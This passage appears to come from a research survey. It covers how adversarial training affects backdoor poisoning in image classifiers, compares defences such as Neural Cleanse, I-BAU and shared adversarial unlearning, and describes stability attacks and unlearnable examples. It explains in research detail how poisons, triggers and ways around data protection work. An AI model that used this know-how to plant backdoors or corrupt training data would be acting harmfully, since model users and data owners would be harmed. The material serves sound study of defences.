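Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from one class, and left the labels correct. The sticker covered 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The attack is weak because it omits a step that Turner and colleagues used, making the poisoned images harder to recognise, which could have interfered with the adversarial training.

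| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the images, so poisoning 5% of the dataset put the sticker on half of the target class. (An ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% there must be a percentage of something else.) With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the attack success rate was still much higher after adversarial training (88.9%) than after ordinary training (15.2%). With 5% poisoned but a sticker of a single pixel, the rates were 69.8% and 31.1%.

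Certified training also made the backdoor attack more successful. Weng and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which trains a network with certificates based on ranges of pixel values. On MNIST, this raised the attack success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeded 99.9% of the time without certified training, so they poisoned only 0.5% of the images. Certified training then raised the rate from 81.8% to 100%. The certificates were still valid because they covered small changes to each pixel, and the sticker made large ones.

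The 81.8% is surprisingly high for ordinary training with so little poison. The certified method required a different network from the one in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, so the choice of network seems to matter a lot too. Robustness usually came with a stronger backdoor in these experiments, but two other results fit this pattern poorly. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that smooth out noise in the activations gave no robustness, yet the attack success rate was 99.6%. On MNIST, a network with both these layers and adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 90.6% but an attack success rate of only 20.8%.

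### Why a robust network learns the trigger

Weng and colleagues argue that the sticker is a robust feature. Suppose a faint natural pattern helps identify birds and changes a pixel by 5 on the 0–255 scale. An attacker with a budget of 8 can reverse it to −3. A sticker that changes the same pixel from 60 to 255 adds 195, which the attacker can only reduce to 187. Adversarial training makes the faint pattern useless and leaves the sticker almost intact, so the network relies more on the sticker. To support this, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected each network's output and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people can also see.

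Turner and colleagues' work suggests a second reason. They strengthened their backdoor by running PGD on the poisoned pictures before training. Adversarial training runs PGD on every training picture, including the poisoned ones, so the defender performs this step for the attacker.

Weng's group tested a trigger that sets the blue channel to zero in a small region. The change is hard to see, and they class it as non-robust. Adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet. This would contradict the robust-feature explanation if the trigger were non-robust, but it is robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which considers only what the attacker can reverse. For example, the trigger lowers a blue value of 120 to 0, and an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise it only to 8.

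### Changing the perturbations used in training

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether the result holds for other perturbation sets. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, using four kinds of inner attack: L∞, L2, spatial changes that move pixels slightly, and changes limited by a measure of how different two images look to people.

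Their first trigger was a three-by-three checkerboard on 0.5% of the images, which kept their correct labels. Under L∞ training on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose with the budget, reached 100% at a budget of 12, and dropped to nearly zero at 16. Weng and colleagues had also varied the strength of the inner attack but had seen only the rise, so the drop was new. It is of little use to a defender, though, because clean accuracy at a budget of 16 was only about 70%.

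Spatial training worked far better against patches. It reduced the checkerboard patch's success rate from 100% without a defence to 3.0%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch, so the network has no stable pattern to learn.

The search for damaging changes also mattered. When training used random spatial changes instead, the patch still succeeded on 45.0% of images at about the same clean accuracy (83.7%). Larger random changes reduced the patch's success rate to 9.9% but also lowered clean accuracy to 80.5%.

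Triggers that cover the whole image gave nearly the opposite result. One attack blends a faint picture of Hello Kitty into each poisoned image. L∞ training with a budget of only 4 cut its success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, with a clean accuracy of 87.2%. Spatial training left the success rate at about 80%. A third type of trigger, WaNet, warps the image very slightly, and all four kinds of training weakened it.

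### What reconciles the two results

| | Weng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations in training | L∞, with a budget of 8 in the main colour-image tests | L∞ from 4 to 16, L2, spatial, perceptual |
| Triggers | Stickers, watermarks, a missing blue channel | Patches, a blended picture, a slight warp |
| Labels of poisoned images | Correct | Correct for patches, changed for the blend and the warp |
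| Share of images poisoned | 0.5% to 5% | 0.3% to 5% |

Where their designs overlap, both groups found that L∞ training at ordinary budgets strengthens a patch backdoor whose images keep their correct labels. Whether the inner attack can disrupt the trigger explains most of their disagreement about how far this result generalises. If it can, the network trains on many damaged versions of the trigger and cannot rely on it. Otherwise, adversarial training removes the competing features and leaves the trigger.

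The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor also depends on the labels of the poisoned examples. When the attacker changes them, the attack's success rate is already close to 100% after ordinary training, so adversarial training can't raise it much further. It can visibly strengthen only backdoors that models learn poorly under ordinary training, and these usually use correct labels.

Neither point explains why the success rate falls at an L∞ budget of 16, since an attacker with that budget still cannot erase a checkerboard. A larger budget may let the inner attack add a faint copy of the trigger to images from other classes, and training on those images with their correct labels would weaken the backdoor. Or the network may be learning less overall, as its low clean accuracy suggests. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

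### Composite adversarial training

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot choose the matching perturbation set. Gao and colleagues therefore combined spatial changes with L∞ changes of up to 2, a method they call composite adversarial training. They tested it against seven triggers, and the table gives the averages. This time they changed the labels of images that carried simple patches, and in the patch attacks they doubled the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images to 1%.

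| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.2% | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.2% | 79.0% | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.2% | 7.8% | 61.8% | 20.8% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.5% | 61.2% | 64.3% | 45.1% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.4% | 56.2% | 5.5% |

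Composite training had the lowest average attack success rate on both datasets, and no trigger exceeded 6% on CIFAR-10. The most successful trigger on CIFAR-100 was a blended random pattern, which worked on 22.9% of images. Composite training needs no clean images, unlike fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which repairs a network with guidance from a second one. However, it reduced clean accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Neural attention distillation would be a reasonable choice for a defender who has some clean CIFAR-10 images and can tolerate an attack success rate of about 8%.

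Gao and colleagues also tried to break adversarial training with an attacker who knows about it. This attacker keeps the trigger out of the training images and instead adds faint perturbations, optimised so that an adversarially trained network will respond to the trigger later. With perturbations of up to 16, the attack succeeded on 48.7% of images after ordinary training but on only 2.5% after L∞ training with a budget of 8. This is weak evidence of safety, because Weng's visible sticker, on the same 1% share of images, succeeded 88.9% of the time against L∞ training with that budget. Gao's attacker did far worse despite knowing about the defence, probably because hiding the trigger made the task much harder. The test also did not include the composite method.

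### Harder to detect, easier to reconstruct

Adversarial training can also weaken two other defences against backdoors, spectral signatures and activation clustering. Before the final training run, both methods train a network on the suspect data and remove images in the target class whose internal activations differ from the rest. Weng and colleagues found that neither method worked against their clean-label sticker when this network was adversarially trained. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 50.1% of the images removed by spectral signatures were poisoned, as were 48.2% of those removed by activation clustering. Half of the target class carried the sticker, so removing images at random would have done about as well. With 1% poisoned, a tenth of the class carried it, and the figures were 10.6% and 9.6%.

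Methods that reconstruct the trigger from a trained network worked better. One of them, Neural Cleanse, can also fine-tune the network to ignore the trigger it finds. It normally works poorly on complicated triggers, such as a watermark across the image. The table shows the attack success rate before and after applying Neural Cleanse.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary training, changed labels | Adversarial training, correct labels |
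|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sticker | 100.0% → 0.1% | 99.9% → 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
| ImageNet, sticker | 98.1% → 2.3% | 65.4% → 1.1% |
| ImageNet, watermark | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

The pattern recovered from the adversarially trained ImageNet network roughly resembled the real watermark, which fits the explanation that robust networks rely on visible features. But the two columns differ in labels as well as training, so some of the improvement may come from the weaker, clean-label attack. The detector comparison has the same problem. Weng and colleagues nevertheless suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick defense against both kinds of attack.

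### Searching for one trigger that works on every image

Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger first and repairs the network afterwards. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, put both steps into one training loop. The defender has a backdoored network and a small set of clean images, and solves

minimise over θ: [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

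In ordinary adversarial training, each image gets its own perturbation, so the maximum over perturbations is taken inside the average over images. Here one δ has to fool the network on all the images, as a fixed trigger does. Zeng and colleagues also set a large limit C on the size of δ, 10 in the L2 norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a three-by-three patch changes a colour image by at most √27 ≈ 5.2, so the allowed perturbations include every trigger of that size.

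They first alternated, as usual, between finding a δ and updating the weights with that δ held fixed. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. One reason they give is that the existing method for finding a shared perturbation adds up perturbations for individual images, which can cancel one another. The other is that Danskin's theorem, which justifies treating δ as fixed, assumes that δ is the true maximum, while the search usually stops short of it.

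Their method, I-BAU, corrects for the second problem by including the way δ would respond to a change in the weights. If H(δ, θ) is the average loss, the gradient becomes

∇_θH + (∇_θδ)ᵀ ∇_δH

At an unconstrained maximum, ∇_δH is zero and the second term disappears, which leaves Danskin's result. Suppose there is one weight, θ, and H = θδ − δ²/2. The best δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its slope at θ = 1 is 1. If the search stops early at δ = 0.8, the first term alone gives 0.8. The slope of H with respect to δ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and δ changes by the same amount as θ, so the second term adds 0.2 and brings the total to the correct slope of 1. In a real network, the program can only estimate how δ responds to the weights, so the correction is approximate.

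Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then used I-BAU to repair the trained networks with 5,000 clean images. For seven triggers with a single target class, the attack success rate fell from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, and clean accuracy fell by one to three points. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the success rate of one trigger from almost 100% to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. I-BAU took 7 seconds on average to bring the success rate below 20%, while Neural Cleanse, which searches each class separately, took 385 seconds.

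### Unlearning the mistakes that two networks share

A single perturbation δ poorly models triggers that vary from image to image. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) returned to a separate perturbation for each image and asked which adversarial examples matter for removing a backdoor.

They start from a simple bound. The backdoor risk is the attack success rate. The adversarial risk is the share of images from outside the target class that some change in S causes the network to misclassify. If S contains the trigger, every image that the trigger fools also counts towards the adversarial risk, so

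backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk

Adversarial training on clean images lowers the adversarial risk, which is an upper bound on the backdoor risk, so it should limit the backdoor. But the gap between the two risks can be large. When Wei's group repaired a network this way, clean accuracy dropped significantly and the backdoor risk fluctuated, because the training mostly fixed errors unrelated to the trigger.

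To focus the training, they compare the network under repair with the original backdoored one. If a triggered image still fools the repaired network, the answer is the target class, which is also the original network's answer. So the only adversarial examples that can matter are those that lead both networks to the same wrong class. The method works as follows:

1. The program makes a copy of the backdoored network to repair and keeps the original unchanged.
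2. For each clean image, it runs five PGD steps to find a change that raises the loss of both networks while keeping their outputs similar. Each pixel may change by up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is 51 on the 0–255 scale.
3. It notes the original network's answer ỹ to the altered image. If ỹ is wrong, it adds the penalty −ln(1 − p(ỹ)), where p(ỹ) is the probability that the copy gives to the same answer.
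4. It updates the copy to lower this penalty together with the ordinary loss on the clean images, then repeats the search.

The penalty is 2.30 if the copy gives the shared wrong answer, ỹ, a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.1. The copy can reduce the penalty by giving any answer other than ỹ, so this part of the training is less restrictive than ordinary adversarial training, which requires the correct class.

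Wei and colleagues compared their method with I-BAU, using 5% of the clean training data for the repair. The table shows some of the attack success rates. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. An input-aware trigger is different for each image.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | I-BAU | Shared unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 95.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 99.9% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
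| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 98.3% | 63.4% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended | 99.7% | 93.0% | 0.1% |

I-BAU searches for a single shared pattern, so its failure against the input-aware trigger is to be expected. Its failure against a plain patch on Tiny ImageNet is harder to explain. Shared unlearning was effective in all five cases, although it lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by about five points.

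A repaired network can still misclassify many images with the trigger even when the attack's success rate is low. After the repair, the CIFAR-10 network classified 91.0% of clean images correctly but only 64.9% of images with the blended trigger. It assigned most of the other triggered images to classes the attacker had not chosen.

Shared unlearning failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet but worked against it on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues point to the size of the trigger. WaNet's largest pixel change averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, and the search allowed changes of at most 0.2. Their explanation agrees with the bound, which holds only if S contains the trigger. But a white patch can change pixels by much more than 0.2, and the method removed that backdoor on both datasets. So the search does not always have to reproduce the trigger, and it may be enough to activate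 the same features inside the network, as Niu and colleagues found for their repair method.

### Defending against both attacks at once

Most repair methods assume that the defender has clean images. The full method of Niu and colleagues, called progressive unified defence, also works when some of the available images are poisoned, and it aims to leave the network resistant to ordinary adversarial examples. It extends their progressive backdoor erasing of 2023. After an initial filter removes the most suspicious images, the program repeats five steps:

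1. It attacks the current network and fine-tunes it on the resulting adversarial examples with their given labels.
2. It fine-tunes on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.
3. It averages the weights of successive versions of the network.
4. It compares the averaged network's outputs with those of the original backdoored network, and discards images on which they disagree strongly, since these are probably poisoned. The filter then checks the rest again.
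5. It trains the network to do badly on the discarded images, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

A linear example shows why the first step affects the backdoor. Suppose a network's score for the target class gives a weight of 0.5 to each of four ordinary pixels and 3 to the trigger pixel. The L2 change that raises the score fastest is proportional to the weights. The length of the weight vector is √(4 × 0.25 + 9) = 3.16, so the trigger pixel's component is 3/3.16, or 95% of the length of the change. Niu and colleagues proved a more general version for linear classifiers. As the backdoor fades, the attack concentrates less on the trigger, and the first step gradually becomes ordinary adversarial training.

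On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training data and no guarantee that it was clean, the method cut the success rates of five attacks from at least 99% to between 0.3% and 1.4%. Clean accuracy fell by less than three points. In a network with a blended backdoor, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 0.2% to 59.4%.

In a separate comparison under PGD, the unified method's robust accuracy was 76.1%, close to the 77.5% of ordinary adversarial training, so it is competitive under the same test. Both figures are above the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached under AutoAttack with far more computation. The PGD test was therefore probably much easier than the usual one, and the absolute figures are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

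The link between adversarial examples and backdoors may also be weaker in networks with many classes. On CIFAR-10, more than 40% of Niu's adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. Only 0.2% of the adversarial examples went to the target class for a blended trigger and at most 0.8% for TrojanNN, no more than the 1% or so expected by chance. The rate was higher for WaNet, at up to 4.1%, and highest for BPP, another subtle trigger. For these two triggers, the changes inside the network also resembled the backdoor's direction.

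Untargeted attacks with a small budget may therefore rarely reach a backdoor when there are many other wrong classes. However, Wei's group removed backdoors from networks with 200 classes, using a budget more than six times as large and a search for shared mistakes. Those networks were also convolutional, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the number of classes.

### How researchers test these defences

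Different groups sometimes report very different results for the same defence. Wei and colleagues found that the input-aware trigger still had a success rate of 63.4% on CIFAR-10 after I-BAU, while Niu and colleagues measured 2.0%. Both groups used the same type of network and about 5% of the clean training data.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running times. Most used triggers with changed labels and rarely tested clean-label attacks. This is a serious omission for adversarial training, which most clearly strengthens a backdoor when the attack uses clean-label patches.

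Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences, including I-BAU. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU reduced the average attack success rate to about 25%, but clean accuracy averaged only about 39%, and it was just as low when there was no backdoor to remove. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell almost to zero. They used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, has little information to guide the tuning.

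Of the defences tested, only Metasift, which selects clean images before training begins, kept ImageNet networks accurate while reducing attack success to 1% or less. On CIFAR-100, however, networks trained using Metasift's default settings had a clean accuracy of about 12%.

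## Poisoned data that undermines adversarial training

Some poisoning attacks use no trigger and are meant to make the whole model worse. In a delusive attack, a form of clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly changes the training images so that a network trained on them does badly on ordinary images. If the attacker has altered every image, the defender can't solve the problem by discarding the altered ones, because none would be left to train on.

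Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed that adversarial training can learn from such data anyway.

### Why small changes to the training data do limited harm

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The clean version of every training image then lies within 8 of the poisoned version. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 looks for the highest loss within that distance of the poisoned image, and the clean image is one of the candidates. The highest loss therefore cannot be lower than the loss on the clean image. Averaged over the data, this gives

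loss on clean data ≤ worst-case loss on poisoned data

The bound holds for any classifier and any poison within the budget, so training that lowers the right-hand side also limits the left. But it is loose, because a network that classifies half of the attacked poisoned images correctly is guaranteed only 50% accuracy on clean ones, and measured accuracy was much higher.

The table shows clean accuracy for ResNet-18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8 for both the poison and the training. DeepConfuse, which Ji Feng and colleagues published in 2019, trains a second network to generate the poison.

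| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Changes towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Changes towards the correct class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One random pattern for each class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| DeepConfuse | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training on the poisoned data reached nearly the same accuracy as adversarial training on clean data. The rest of the gap to 94.6% is the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses. Random noise of the same size helped very little, so the search for damaging changes is essential.

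*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* helps explain the second row. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) suggests that if an attacker adds a cat's non-robust features to a picture of a dog and keeps the label "dog", the network learns that those features mean "dog". It then misreads real cats. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features, so the network does not learn the false association.

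The defender often needs a smaller perturbation budget than the attacker. In a test with poison of L2 size 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.25 when the poison was computed separately for each image and 0.4 when it was an optimised pattern shared by a class. For random patterns, about 0.1 was enough.

Which perturbations adversarial training allows can matter more than how large they are. One dataset stacks an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and ordinary networks learn to use only the digit. With the digits randomised, an ordinary network's accuracy was 49.1%, about what guessing would give. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same limit on every pixel, which did not help. Tao and colleagues let the inner attack change the digit freely but not the photograph, and accuracy with randomised digits rose to 91.2%.

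### Poison that leaves clean accuracy in place

These tests mostly measured clean accuracy. A year later, largely the same group examined robust accuracy in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced stability attacks, which alter the training data so that adversarial training no longer makes the network robust.

They explain the attack with a variant of the task from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature has mean y, many weak features have mean ηy, and all are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For example, there might be 10,000 weak features, with η = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.04 when the classifier is in use.

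| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, weighted by their means | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Strong feature alone | 97.7% | 97.3% |

Ordinary training on clean data gives the first classifier, and adversarial training on clean data with a budget of 0.04 gives the second. Now suppose a poisoner moves every feature in the training data by 0.04 towards the correct label. The inner attack in adversarial training moves the features back the other way:

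| Mean, for inputs labelled +1 | Strong feature | Each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Poisoned data | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| Poisoned data, inner attack of 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Poisoned data, inner attack of 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned data, inner attack of 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

With a training budget of 0.04, the inner attack uses its whole budget to undo the poison, so the result is the same as ordinary training on clean data. The classifier uses all the weak features and has a robust accuracy of 0.3%. With a budget of 0.05, each weak feature is still slightly useful, and because there are 10,000 of them, robust accuracy is only 6.8%. At 0.06, the weak features become useless and the classifier relies on the strong one. Tao and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers in this model, the training budget must be at least ε + η, where ε is the size of the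 poison.

Moving the features away from the correct label has the opposite effect. The weak features now have a mean of −0.02 for inputs labelled +1, so ordinary training gives them the wrong sign and the resulting classifier gets only 0.3% of clean inputs right. But an inner attack of 0.04 can push that mean back past zero, so adversarial training ignores the weak features and produces the robust classifier. This poison therefore doesn't harm adversarial training, although the one that ordinary training tolerates does.

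### Stability attacks on images

To poison real images, Tao and colleagues first trained a network adversarially with a small budget of 2. They then ran 100 PGD steps on each training image to lower the loss on the correct label, changing each pixel by up to 8. These changes strengthen features that the network already associates with the right class. A slightly robust network worked better than an ordinary one, probably because the victim's inner attack erases its features less easily.

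The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks that the researchers trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. All the attacks at use had a budget of 8.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 82.2% | 50.6% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned away from the correct class | 8 | 77.4% | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| Stability attack | 8 | 88.1% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
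| Stability attack | 14 | 80.0% | 52.9% | 48.6% |

At the usual budget, the stability attack cut robust accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly 12 points and raised clean accuracy by six. Someone who compared the two networks only on clean images would therefore choose the one trained on poisoned data.

Adversarial training copes fairly well with small changes to the training data or to the model's inputs during use, when only one of these attacks occurs. When both occur, they interact, and the poisoned training data makes the later attack more effective, even if the two attackers don't cooperate.

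To check whether the poisoned network had also learned more non-robust features, the researchers repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using the poisoned network to alter the images. A new network trained on these images classified 56.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 27.5% when the altered images came from a network trained on clean data. The poisoned network had therefore learned far more non-robust features, as the Gaussian model predicts.

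The attack also worked on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by between 5.6 and 15.1 points and clean accuracy rose. It transferred to five other network designs. However, the attacker altered the whole training set in these tests. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, robust accuracy under PGD was 49.2%, close to the 50.6% for fully clean data. With 20% clean, it was 43.7%, which was better than the 38.0% from training on that clean 20% alone. The attack is therefore more useful to an organisation that publishes a whole dataset than to an outsider who can add only some of the images.

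### How large the training budget must be

The Gaussian model gives a minimum budget for one kind of data. Tao and colleagues also proved that a training budget of 2ε is enough for any data if the poison and the later attack are each limited to ε. The proof extends the 2021 argument. A poisoned training image is at most ε from its clean version, and an attacked version of the clean image is at most another ε away. Every input the later attacker could make from the clean image is therefore within 2ε of the poisoned one, which is the range the inner attack searches.

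The two limits do not have to be equal. If the poison has size a and the later attack has size b, the same reasoning gives

worst-case loss within b of clean data ≤ worst-case loss within a + b of poisoned data

The defender's budget has to cover the changes at training (a) and at use (b) together. With a = 8 and b = 0, clean accuracy requires a budget of 8, which matches the earlier result. Robustness to later attacks of size 8 requires a budget of up to 16, so a budget of 8, which protects against either change alone, may not protect against both.

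On CIFAR-10, the best budget for PGD training was 14, slightly below the theoretical 16. It fully restored robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 80.0%. Most of that drop reversed an increase caused by the poison, and the final clean accuracy was only 2.2 points lower than with clean data and the usual budget. TRADES did best with a budget of 12, reaching 79.6% clean accuracy and 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Keeping the budget at 8 and blurring the training images helped less, giving 40.1% under AutoAttack.

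A defender who suspects poisoning rarely knows its size, and trying several training budgets means repeating a compute-intensive run. Large budgets are also impractical. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes a poison that reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.7% to 0.57%. Tao and colleagues point out that this poison had a budget of 32. To cover both it and an attack of 8, the defender would need a training budget of 40, far beyond the range in which CIFAR-10 networks learn well. Visible stickers used as backdoor triggers pose the same problem, since they change pixels by even more.

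### Lowering accuracy despite a large enough budget

The bound also does not determine how low the worst-case loss on poisoned data can go. If a poisoner makes that loss hard to reduce, the inequality still holds but no longer guarantees much.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, designed a poison that undermines adversarial training. Most earlier poisons altered non-robust features, which adversarially trained models largely don't use. Wen and colleagues instead used a robust network to find changes that make the features of different classes overlap, which they call entangled features. With a perturbation budget of 8 for both the poison and the training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13.3 points. This drop was about seven times that caused by earlier methods, and equal to the effect of removing 83% of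 the training data.

This is an exception to the view that adversarial training with an equal budget makes poisoning almost harmless, but the network remained usable. Poisoners can also target a single input. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) altered a small fraction of the training data, keeping the labels correct, to control an adversarially trained network's output on one chosen input. The bound gives little protection against this, because the average loss over all the data can stay low while the loss on one example is high.

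### Unlearnable examples

Some people poison data to protect it. A photographer who does not want companies to train on published pictures can add faint noise that makes them useless for training. Hanxun Huang and colleagues called such data unlearnable examples in 2021. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) treats an attempt to learn from this data as the attack. The attacker can then use adversarial training to get around the protection.

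Huang's method adds error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss until the network has almost nothing left to learn from the picture. Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting failure with catastrophic overfitting. The noise protects the data against ordinary training, but the inner attack in adversarial training raises the loss again.

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed noise that keeps the loss low even after that attack. They train a noise generator with the objective

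minimise over θ: the average of [ minimum over ‖u‖ ≤ ρᵤ of ( maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρₐ of L(θ, x + u + δ, y) ) ]

Here u is the protective noise and δ is the change that adversarial training will make later. The linear classifier from the hand-worked example shows why ρᵤ has to be larger than ρₐ. Its weights have an L1 norm of 3.5, and it gave a clean input a score of 1.0. Protective noise of 0.2 raises the score by 0.7, to 1.7. A training attack of 0.1 then lowers it by 0.35, to 1.35, so the loss is still lower than on the clean input. A training attack of 0.2 lowers it by 0.7, back to 1.0, which cancels the protection. Fu and colleagues proved that, for any network, protective noise no larger than the training attack cannot push the worst-case loss below the clean loss.

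Their noise also has to survive the cropping and flipping that training programs routinely apply to images, so the researchers average over such transformations when they compute it. Without this step, a CIFAR-10 network trained on the protected images with a budget of 4 reached 89.4% clean accuracy, about the same as one trained on clean images. With it, accuracy was 48.2%.

Partial protection is less effective. When Fu and colleagues protected 80% of the images, a network trained with a budget of 4 reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 79.4% when trained on only the unprotected 20%, so it was learning from the protected images. With a training budget of 2, accuracy was 83.0% with the protected images and 83.4% without them, so they did not help.

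### The contest in 2025 and 2026

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with protective noise of up to 8. The table gives clean accuracy after training with different budgets, and lower accuracy means better protection. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) trains its noise against random changes instead of worst-case ones.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 6 | Budget 8 |
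|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| *Stable Unlearnable Example* | 14.8% | 19.4% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

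The methods from Fu's group and *Stable Unlearnable Example* protect the data only while the training budget is no more than about half the size of the noise. Entangled features show the opposite pattern, with little effect on ordinary training. The 2026 method is the first in this comparison to substantially harm training at every budget, including one equal to the size of the noise. It makes the internal features of images in the same class as similar as possible. Zhu and colleagues argue that this reduces the mutual information between the features of clean and poisoned images, which measures how much one set of features reveals about the other.

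*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its protected data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original data. The baseline appears to be ordinary training, so part of the gap would come from adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy even on clean data.

The protection can now be defeated without adversarial training, and with less computation. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the protected images as JPEGs before training, accuracy was above 80% for every protection method they tried, including 81.4% for their own. The same compression gave 82.7% on clean images, so the protection had almost no effect left. Cleaning the images with a generative model raised accuracy on their protected data to 86.2%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural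 Tangent Generalization Attacks*, likewise found that both adversarial training and image transformations weaken an older form of protection designed to work against unknown networks.

The data owner is at a disadvantage because the noise is fixed once the pictures are public, while whoever trains on them can then choose the budget, the compression and the network. They may also start from a network pretrained on other images. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that most protection methods assume training from scratch and that their effect on pretrained networks is largely unexplored.

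## Effects on privacy, model theft and fairness

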